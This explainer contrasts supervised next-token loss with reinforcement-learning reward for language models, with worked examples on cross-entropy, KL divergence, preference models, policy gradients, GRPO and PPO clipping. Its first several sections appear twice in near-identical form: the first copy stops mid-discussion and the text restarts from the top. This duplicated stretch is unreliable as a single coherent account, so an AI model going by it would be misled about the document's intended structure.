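# How reward and supervised loss differ as training signals for language models

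## What the loss and the reward measure

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, and its tokens average 4.79 characters on English web pages (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025, *Large language models and the entropy of English*). Given the tokens so far, the model returns the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to one. After "The capital of France is", a good model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over the rest of the vocabulary, including "a", "known" and "located". To produce text, software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the passage, and runs the model again on the longer passage.

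The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, possibly billions of them. Training changes them in small steps. Wolfe's *Basics of Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* describes a step of ordinary supervised training: take a small batch of examples, let the model predict, compute a score for the predictions, compute the gradient of that score, and update the weights. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the score would change if only that weight changed. The update moves every weight slightly in the direction that improves the score. Such a step can use either the supervised loss or the reward as its score.

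Developers usually train a model in three phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on a much smaller set of prompts with chosen answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Olmo 3, a family of models with published data and code for every stage, illustrates the relative sizes of these phases. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then long documents. The reasoning version then went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples and reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts. For the larger model, everything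 up to the long documents took about 47 days and the rest took about nine.

Between SFT and reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 has one more stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes the model directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that DPO avoids the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop that training from human preferences otherwise needs. The order of the phases can vary. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model, started with supervised training, moved to large-scale reinforcement learning, returned to supervised training on about 800,000 samples, and then used reinforcement learning again.

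SFT and pretraining use the same loss function. Apart from the data, the practical difference is that SFT excludes the prompt tokens from the loss, so the model learns to produce answers rather than to predict what users will ask. SFT still has a large effect on behaviour. In Lambert's example, a pretrained model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" may well continue the list by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, while the model answers the question after SFT.

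### The supervised loss

The supervised loss for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61 nats using the natural logarithm, or 2.32 bits using the base-two logarithm. The loss is 0 at a probability of 1, 0.69 nats at 0.5, and 4.61 nats at 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. It doesn't depend on how the model divided the remaining probability among the wrong tokens.

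For a passage of T tokens, the loss is the average:

L = −(1/T) Σ log q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here q is the model's probability for token xₜ, given all the tokens before it. The loss uses a logarithm because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the passage has probability 0.09, its total loss is 2.41 nats, and its average loss is 0.80 nats per token. Lowering the average loss on a collection of text is therefore the same as raising the probability of that collection. The loss is also commonly called cross-entropy.

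People often report the loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the loss in nats. A loss of 1.61 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 5, which can be read as the uncertainty of choosing among five equally likely tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over OLMo 2's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 100,278, or a loss of 11.5 nats. Trained models have much lower losses. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports 2.56 nats per token, a perplexity of about 13.

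A token's loss, expressed in bits, is also about how much space a compression program needs to store the token using the model's probabilities, so a model with a lower loss produces smaller files. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated how many bits of information English carries per letter by having people guess the next letter of a text. Scheibner and colleagues remark that developers now train language models, in essence, to maximise performance at this guessing game. The figure of 2.56 nats per token equals 3.7 bits, which at three or four characters per token is close to Shannon's estimate of one bit per character.

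### Why the loss has a floor

No model can drive the loss on fresh text to zero, because writers have choices. Imagine a context after which half of all writers continue with "big" and half with "large". A model that gives each word 0.5 has learnt everything there is to learn here, and it still loses 0.69 nats every time. A model that gives "big" 0.9 and "large" 0.1 does well half the time and badly the other half, and averages 1.20 nats. The first figure is the entropy of the text, the average loss of a perfect predictor. The excess of 0.51 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the model from the text. In general, for a true distribution P and a model Q,

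loss = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The entropy does not depend on the model. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) therefore calls the entropy the irreducible loss and the divergence the reducible loss, and finds that the reducible loss shrinks as a power law when models, datasets or computing budgets grow. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) fits an exponent of 0.222 for the Qwen2.5 family of open models, which means that doubling the model's size removes about a seventh of the reducible loss.

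Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate the floor for web text collected in August 2026 at 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.334. When a model sees at most 512 bytes of context, they estimate a floor of 0.593 bits per byte, and the large open model Kimi-K2-Base reaches 0.638. If that estimate is right, only about seven per cent of Kimi's loss is error, and the rest comes from the unpredictability of the text.

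I would not lean hard on such figures, though, since the floor is difficult to locate.

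## What the loss and the reward measure

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, and on English web pages its tokens average 4.79 characters (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025, *Large language models and the entropy of English*). Given the tokens so far, the model returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary, with the probabilities adding up to one. After "The capital of France is", a good model might assign 0.9 to "Paris" and divide the remaining 0.1 among "a", "known", "located" and the rest of the vocabulary. To produce text, software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the passage, and runs the model again.

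The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, possibly billions of them. Each step of ordinary supervised training, as Wolfe describes it in *Basics of Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, takes a small batch of examples, has the model predict, computes a score for the predictions, computes the gradient of that score, and updates the weights. The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the score would change if that weight alone moved. The update moves the weights a little in the direction that improves the score. The supervised loss and the reward are two different scores that such a step can use.

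Developers usually train a model in three phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this prediction on a much smaller set of prompts with chosen answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the proportions for a family of models whose developers published the data and code for every stage. The models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. The reasoning version next went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples and finally reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts. For the larger model, everything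 up to the long documents took about 47 days, and the rest took about nine.

Olmo 3 adds a stage between SFT and reinforcement learning called direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes the model on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. DPO avoids the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop that training from human preferences otherwise needs (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). The order of the phases can also vary. Lambert (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model, began with supervised training, moved to large-scale reinforcement learning, returned to supervised training on about 800,000 samples, and then used reinforcement learning again.

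SFT and pretraining use the same loss function. Apart from the data, the practical difference is that SFT excludes prompt tokens from the loss, so the model learns to produce answers rather than to predict what users will ask. SFT still changes the model's behaviour substantially. In Lambert's example, a pretrained model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, but after SFT it answers the question.

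### The supervised loss

The supervised loss for a single token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, or 2.32 bits if the logarithm is to base two. The loss is zero for a probability of 1, 0.69 nats for 0.5, and 4.61 nats for 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. It does not depend on how the model divided the remaining probability among the wrong tokens.

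For a passage of T tokens, the loss is the average:

L = −(1/T) Σ log q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here q is the model's probability for token xₜ, given all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the passage has a probability of 0.09, a total loss of 2.41 nats, and an average loss of 0.80 nats per token. Lowering the average loss on a collection of text therefore raises the probability the model gives that collection. This loss is also commonly called cross-entropy.

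People often report the loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the loss in nats. A loss of 1.61 nats is a perplexity of 5, the same as for a uniform choice among five tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over OLMo 2's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 100,278, or a loss of 11.5 nats. Trained models have much lower perplexity. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports 2.56 nats per token, a perplexity of about 13.

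The loss also measures how well a model can compress text. A compression program that uses the model's probabilities can store a token in about as many bits as the token's loss, measured in bits, so a model with a lower loss makes smaller files. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text to estimate the same quantity for English, the amount of information it carries. Scheibner and colleagues remark that performance at his guessing game is essentially the objective on which developers now train language models. The loss of 2.56 nats per token equals 3.7 bits, which at three or four characters per token is close to Shannon's own estimate of one bit per character.

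### Why the loss has a floor

No model can drive the loss on fresh text to zero, because writers have choices. Imagine a context after which half of all writers continue with "big" and half with "large". A model that gives each word 0.5 has learnt everything there is to learn here, and its loss is still 0.69 nats every time. A model that gives "big" 0.9 and "large" 0.1 does well half the time and badly the other half, and averages 1.20 nats. The 0.69 is the entropy of the text, the average loss of a perfect predictor. The excess of 0.51 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the text and the model. In general, for a true distribution P and a model Q,

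loss = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The entropy does not depend on the model, so *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) calls it the irreducible loss and calls the divergence the reducible loss. The paper finds that the reducible loss shrinks as a power law when models, datasets or computing budgets grow. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) reports a fitted exponent of 0.222 for the Qwen2.5 family of open models, so doubling a model's size removes about a seventh of the reducible loss.

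Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also estimate the floor, putting it at 0.317 nats per byte (range 0.260 to 0.334) for web text collected in August 2026. In a separate setting, with contexts of 512 bytes, they estimate it at 0.593 bits per byte, and the large open model Kimi-K2-Base reaches a loss of 0.638. If that estimate is right, only about seven per cent of Kimi's loss is model error, and the rest comes from the unpredictability of the text itself.

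Such figures deserve some caution, since the floor is hard to locate. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that nobody can tell from the loss, without asking human readers, how much of it is the text's own entropy and how much is the model's error. Good calibration does not show that the error is small. A model is calibrated if the tokens to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent turn up 70 per cent of the time, but a model that ignored the context and always reported the overall frequency of each token would pass that test perfectly. The floor also depends on the length of the context, and is higher for a model that sees one page than for one that sees the whole book. Scheibner and colleagues found that on web pages the loss was still falling slowly after some 10,000 characters of preceding text, with no sign of levelling off, whereas on poems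 it seemed to reach a plateau.

### Reward and its graders

A reward is a number r(x, y) that a grader assigns to the model's complete answer y, given the prompt x. Each complete answer that the model samples during training is called a rollout.

The simplest grader is a program that checks the model's answer. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final answer with the known solution and returns 1 or 0; for a programming task, it runs the code against tests. Researchers call training with such a grader reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The average of such a reward over many rollouts is the pass rate, the share of answers that the program marks correct. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that a deterministic check determines whether an answer is right, but the designer must still decide what to reward and by how much, because they may also care about style,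 consistency or length.

For most requests, no such program exists. Nobody can write a test for a good letter of condolence, but people can usually say which of two letters they prefer, and a second model can learn to predict their choices. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They asked hired labellers to rank four to nine answers to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. They then removed the final layer of a language model and trained the model to output a single score for a prompt and an answer.

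The formula that links scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. If two answers have scores a and b, the probability that a person prefers the answer with score a is

P = exp(a) / [exp(a) + exp(b)] = 1 / [1 + exp(b − a)]

With scores of 2 and 1, the preference model gives a probability of 0.73 that a person will choose the first answer. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, which is 0.31 nats if the person chose the first answer and 1.31 nats if they chose the second. This is the same loss used in supervised training. A language model also computes its next-token probabilities by exponentiating a score for every token and dividing by the total, but it has a hundred thousand options instead of two. A reward of this kind is therefore first trained as a supervised prediction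 of people's choices. The preference loss also has a floor above zero because people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that two of their labellers agreed about 73 per cent of the time.

A third kind of grader is a language model that acts as a judge. It receives judging instructions, the prompt and the answers, and returns a verdict. In an early example that Lambert reproduces, the judge is told to give a short explanation and then choose one assistant, the other, or a tie, without favouring the longer answer or the one that comes first. More recently, developers have broken quality into a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. The judge assesses each criterion, and a program combines the results into one number. Developers also combine different kinds of grader. Olmo 3's developers used checking programs and an AI judge in the same run, on mathematics, code, instruction following and general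 chat.

### The two numbers as measurements

The loss has a unit and a minimum, and one can compute it for every token of any text, including another model's answers, without having the model generate anything. Two models can be tested on exactly the same passage, and the same model gets the same number each time. The one complication is that loss per token is not comparable between models whose tokens differ in length, because a model with longer tokens makes fewer and harder predictions. Scheibner and colleagues therefore convert to loss per character, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues to loss per byte.

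Unlike the loss, a preference model's reward has no natural zero. In the Bradley–Terry formula, only the difference between two scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 predict the same choices as scores of 2 and 1. That difference is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers one answer to the other. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. A 1 from a checking program and a 1 from a preference model measure different things, so a designer who adds them together has to choose how much weight to give each.

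The reward can be computed only after the model has written an answer, so different models are graded on different text. The reward also varies with sampling. If a model's true pass rate on a prompt is one half, a sample of eight rollouts will contain exactly four correct ones only about 27 per cent of the time. The whole answer, which may run to thousands of tokens, usually receives a single number. The main exceptions are process reward models, which Lambert describes as scoring each step of a chain of reasoning as correct, neutral or incorrect.

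The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Take the question about the capital of France, with "The capital of France is Paris." as the given answer. One model writes this sentence with probability 0.05 and otherwise just "Paris." A second model writes it with probability 0.5 and otherwise "The capital of France is Lyon." The total loss on the given answer is 3.00 nats for the first model and 0.69 for the second, so the second predicts that answer much better. But a program that checks for the right city gives the first model an average reward of 1 and the second 0.5.

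The loss and the reward also diverged within a single SFT run for InstructGPT. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, which is normally a reason to stop. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes because the preference model's score and the ratings from human labellers kept improving. A plausible explanation is that the model was growing too sure of particular wordings, which a logarithmic loss penalizes heavily but which matters little to a reader who wants a good answer. The loss measures how well a model predicts the given text, while the reward measures how well its answers satisfy a fallible grader.

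### On-policy and off-policy training, and the direction of KL

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write the two objectives next to each other. With π(y | x) for the probability that the model answers prompt x with y, they are:

SFT: minimise the average of −log π(y | x), with x and y from a dataset

Reinforcement learning: maximise the average of r(x, y), with x from a dataset and y from π

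The source of y also differs. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to do next. Training is on-policy when the text comes from the model in its current state, and off-policy otherwise. Pretraining and most SFT are off-policy. For example, the answers in Olmo 3's SFT data came largely from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Reinforcement learning is mostly on-policy because its usual algorithms, policy-gradient methods, raise or lower the probability of answers that the model has just sampled. Lambert notes that researchers working on preference tuning often use "on-policy" more loosely, to include text from a slightly earlier version of the same model.

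The same question of whose text one averages over decides the order of the terms in a KL divergence. The formula takes its average over the distribution that stands first, and swapping the two changes the answer. Let P give "big" and "large" 0.5 each, and let Q give them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats

KL(Q ‖ P) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats

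In the KL divergence for the supervised loss, the text comes first and the model second. Reinforcement learning often includes a KL divergence too, as a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version, and in the standard form that Lambert gives, the model under training comes first. The difference between the two orders becomes extreme when a model drops an option altogether. If Q gave "big" a probability of 1 and never wrote "large", KL(P ‖ Q) would be infinite, because half of the text would be a word to which the model gives a probability of 0. KL(Q ‖ P) would be only 0.69 nats, because it averages over the model's own output, where "large" never occurs.

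## How each number becomes a change in the weights

For both the supervised loss and the reward, the calculation of the gradient runs through the raw scores that the network computes just before it produces probabilities. Each token has one raw score z, also called a logit, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

P(j) = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zₖ)

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, and in some context the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The push on a token is the change that the training signal specifies for its raw score. The learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step, scales the push down. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) splits the gradient for the weights into two factors: the push on the raw scores, and the rate at which each raw score changes with each weight. The second factor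 depends on the network's architecture and is the same for either signal, so loss and reward differ in the push. The scores do not change exactly as the push specifies, because the same weights also determine the scores in every other context.

### The push from the supervised loss

If c is the token that actually came next, the logarithm of its probability is

log P(c) = z_c − log Σ exp(zₖ)

Raising z_c raises the first term by the same amount. Raising any score zⱼ, including z_c, raises the second term at the rate P(j). The derivative of log P(c) is therefore 1 − P(c) for the correct token's score and −P(j) for every other score. In other words, the push is a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest, minus the predicted probabilities. If the text has B,

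(0, 1, 0) − (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) = (−0.7, +0.8, −0.1)

The pushes add up to zero. The push on A is seven times the push on C because the model gave A seven times the probability. The push on B depends on how far B's probability was from 1. It is 0.8 here, and would be 0.1 if the model had already given B a probability of 0.9. Each token in a training text is the correct answer at its own position and produces its own set of pushes.

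### The push from the reward

The quantity that reinforcement learning tries to raise is the average reward,

J = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y)

where the sum runs over every possible answer y to the prompt x. The weights affect π, the probability of each answer. They do not affect r(x, y), because the grade of a given answer to a given prompt stays the same however likely the model is to write it. Differentiating therefore gives

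∇J = Σ r(x, y) ∇π(y | x)

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. The reward enters only as a multiplier, and no gradient passes through the grader. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimization, makes the same point about the environment in reinforcement learning generally: its functions do not contain the model's weights, so their gradients are zero. The grader can be a program that returns 0 or 1, or a person, neither of which has a derivative to offer. When the grader is itself a neural network, the method still uses only the number that comes out.

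Nobody can compute this sum directly. With a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, there are more than 10⁵⁰ possible answers of just ten tokens. Sampling a few answers would normally solve such a problem, but as Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, points out, ∇π is not a probability distribution, so one cannot sample from it. The remedy is a rule from calculus. The derivative of a logarithm is ∇ log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π = π ∇ log π. Substituting this gives

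∇J = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)

The sum is now an average over answers drawn from the model. Training software can estimate it by sampling some answers, multiplying the gradient of each answer's log-probability by its reward, and taking the mean. Sampling already accounts for the factor π, because likelier answers turn up more often. This average is the policy gradient, and the simplest algorithm that uses it is called REINFORCE.

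The gradient of the log-probability is the same quantity that supervised training uses. Each rollout therefore produces the push that supervised training on that rollout would produce, times its grade. Suppose that in the three-token example only B earns a reward of 1, and A and C earn 0. If the model samples A or C, the push is zero. If it samples B, the push is (−0.7, +0.8, −0.1). The model samples B one time in five, so the average push is

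0.2 × (−0.7, +0.8, −0.1) = (−0.14, +0.16, −0.02)

The average reward push is exactly 0.2 times the supervised push, where 0.2 is the model's probability of writing B. The same holds for long answers. If one answer earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the average reward update points in the same direction as supervised training on that answer, scaled by the probability that the model writes it. If the model writes that answer once in a million attempts, the average update is a million times weaker than the supervised one.

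### Baselines and advantages

The push from a single sample can differ greatly from the average push. Suppose the grader added 10 to every reward, so that A and C earned 10 and B earned 11. A sample of A would then push the scores by 10 × (0.3, −0.2, −0.1) = (+3, −2, −1), which is a strong push towards a wrong answer. Samples of B and C would cancel this in the long run, leaving the average push at (−0.14, +0.16, −0.02), but a small batch could easily push the scores in the wrong direction.

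Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline b from the reward. This leaves the average update unchanged as long as b does not depend on which answer the model sampled. The baseline's contribution to the average is

b Σ π ∇ log π = b Σ ∇π = b ∇ Σ π = b ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the logarithm rule backwards, and the last two use the fact that the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, whatever the weights are. The baseline b is usually the model's expected reward on the prompt, which is 0.2 when only B earns a reward. The advantage is the reward minus the baseline, so it is positive for rollouts that do better than expected and negative for those that do worse.

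| Sampled token | How often | Push without a baseline | Advantage | Push with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | (0, 0, 0) | −0.2 | (−0.06, +0.04, +0.02) |
| B | 0.2 | (−0.7, +0.8, −0.1) | +0.8 | (−0.56, +0.64, −0.08) |
| C | 0.1 | (0, 0, 0) | −0.2 | (+0.14, +0.04, −0.18) |
| Average | | (−0.14, +0.16, −0.02) | 0 | (−0.14, +0.16, −0.02) |

The average update is the same with and without the baseline, but the baseline reduces the variance of the updates by about 40 per cent. It also lets the model learn from every sample, including the wrong ones.

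A single wrong sample can mislead the model, though. When the model samples C and the grader marks it wrong, the update raises A, which is also wrong, more than it raises B, because a negative advantage raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to their current probabilities. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for a model that spreads its probability over a few dominant tokens. They show that after a negative update on one of these tokens, the lost probability goes mostly to the others. They consider this useful when the other tokens begin different valid solutions. When the dominant alternative is another mistake, the update strengthens that mistake, and other samples have to reverse the effect. In the table, a sample of B pushes A down by 0.56, and a sample of A pushes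 it down by 0.06.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) shows in a lemma that the average push on a token's raw score is the token's probability times its advantage. This shortcut gives 0.7 × (−0.2) = −0.14 for A, 0.2 × 0.8 = +0.16 for B, and 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.02 for C, as before.

Now suppose that B and C are both good answers and both earn a reward of 1. The expected reward rises to 0.3, so A has an advantage of −0.3 and B and C have +0.7 each. The average push is

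(0.7 × −0.3, 0.2 × 0.7, 0.1 × 0.7) = (−0.21, +0.14, +0.07)

The scores of both good answers rise. Supervised training on a text that contains B would still lower C's score by 0.1, because the loss counts every token other than the given one as wrong.

A single rewarded sample of B has the same effect on C's score as the supervised label, and C's score rises only because the model sometimes samples C too. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) concludes that rewarding one token takes probability from all the others, including good ones that the model has rarely sampled. Rewarding a token does lower the raw scores of all the others, but it doesn't always lower their probabilities, which depend on how the scores compare. After a small step on a rewarded B, C's probability rises slightly from 0.1 because A's score falls much further than C's, although C's probability still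 falls relative to B's.

### GRPO

The expected reward on a prompt is unknown, so an algorithm has to estimate it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that developers used in early training from human feedback, trains a second network, the value model, to predict it. The value model is usually about as large as the language model and takes up a lot of memory. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to avoid it. GRPO samples several rollouts for the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. It then divides by the standard deviation of their rewards:

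advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

If two of eight rollouts for a mathematics problem are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. To avoid dividing zero by zero, the formula in practice adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation, as Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*. Every advantage is then zero, so the group gives no update.

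Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when rewards are 0 or 1, the update from a group is the difference between two averages, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards. The difference is the average gradient of the correct rollouts' log-probabilities minus the same average for the wrong ones, and it gives the update its direction. The multiplier is the standard deviation even though GRPO divides by it, because without the division the multiplier would be the standard deviation squared.

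| Correct out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Multiplier in GRPO | Multiplier without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

An evenly split group produces the strongest update with or without the division, but the division changes how much uneven groups count. A group with one correct rollout in eight counts for two thirds as much as an even split with the division, and less than half as much without it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a bias, and proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO that drops the division. Lambert answers that dropping it has a drawback, because a hard problem that the model solves once in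 eight attempts may be where it has most to learn. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while the version without the division stalled. That supports Lambert's concern, though the simulation was much simpler than a language model, since each prompt was a single adjustable number unconnected to the others.

The proof above requires a baseline that does not depend on the rollout being evaluated, but the group mean includes that rollout's own reward. This is harmless, because subtracting the mean of all eight rewards gives 7/8 of the result of subtracting the mean of the other seven, which is a proper baseline, and the learning rate can compensate for this constant factor. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes what the algorithm optimizes. Bay and Yearick explain that, for large groups, GRPO optimizes the average of 2 arcsin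 √p instead of the average pass rate p. This function is steepest when p is near 0 or 1.

Groups with no update are common. If a model has a pass rate of one half on a prompt, eight rollouts will be all right or all wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. At a pass rate of 5 per cent, all eight will be wrong about two times in three. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured pass rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44 per cent of groups of eight would produce no update. One remedy is a larger group. They estimate that reaching 95 per cent of the update from a very large group takes 11 rollouts at a pass rate of one half and 69 at a pass rate of 5 per cent. Another algorithm, DAPO, discards the groups with no update and samples more prompts to replace them. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical manual on reinforcement learning for language models, lists the variance within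 groups among the first things to check when the reward is stuck at zero.

### One grade for many tokens

The grader usually returns one number for a whole answer, whose log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities:

log π(y | x) = Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The advantage multiplies the gradient of this sum, so it scales every token's gradient by the same number. In the group of eight, that number is +1.73 for each token of a correct rollout, including any false start that the model later abandoned. It is −0.58 for each token of a wrong rollout, even if the first nine steps were right and the tenth was wrong.

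Crediting every token with the answer's grade is crude, but it follows from the information available. OpenAI's tutorial shows that an action needs credit only for the rewards that come after it. An answer is graded after its last token, so any of its tokens could have contributed to the grade, and the grade alone isn't enough to identify which ones did.

Comparing rollouts partly separates the tokens that helped from those that didn't. Suppose all eight answers have the same length and start with the same token. That token gets a total of 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58 = 0, apart from rounding, so it adds nothing to the update. If the two correct rollouts and two of the wrong ones share the same second token, that token gets a total of +2.31. If the other four wrong rollouts share a different second token, that one gets −2.31. Tokens that make success more likely therefore become more probable on average,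 but it can take many rollouts to separate them from tokens that happened to appear alongside them. Supervised training doesn't have this problem because it compares the model's prediction with a given token at each position.

Some methods assign different values to different tokens. PPO's value model predicts the final reward after each token, so a token that sharply raises the prediction gets more credit. But *DeepSeekMath* says it may be hard to train a value model to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. The paper also describes a version of GRPO with a process reward model, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for the current step and all later steps.

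Spreading the grade over tokens also requires a choice about how to treat length. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens in each rollout before it averages over rollouts. Each token in a correct answer therefore gets 1.73 / 100 = 0.0173 if the answer has 100 tokens, but 0.0043 if it has 400. For wrong answers, the figures are −0.0058 and −0.0014. The update thus favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests that this may partly explain why the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, kept growing during training. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides some experimental support, since a simpler training method that used both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than one that used only correct answers. Dr. GRPO instead divides by the same constant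 for every rollout, and DAPO gives each token in the batch equal weight. Lambert thinks the best choice depends on the training setup.

### Clipping

Generating rollouts is slow, so developers prefer to take several training steps on the same batch. The policy gradient does not strictly allow this, because it averages over answers from the current model, and after one step the rollouts come from a slightly older version. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), who introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that repeated steps on one batch often led to destructively large updates.

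PPO uses two devices to prevent this. The first is the ratio ρ of a token's probability under the current model to its probability when the model sampled it. Weighting by ρ corrects for the change in how often the current model would write that token. The second is a limit on how far this ratio can move with any benefit. For a token with advantage A, PPO maximizes the average of

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A]

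where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. A typical value of ε is 0.2.

In the three-token example, suppose the model samples B, with a probability of 0.2 and a positive advantage. Training steps on this batch can raise B's probability to 0.24, where ρ = 1.2. Beyond that, the objective is flat, so the sample contributes no gradient. A sample of A with a negative advantage likewise stops contributing once A's probability has fallen from 0.7 to 0.56. The minimum in the formula matters when a probability has moved the wrong way. If updates for other text had lowered B's probability to 0.15, the unclipped term would apply, and the sample would still contribute its full gradient toward raising B. A probability can still move past the clipping limit, because updates for other text change the same weights.

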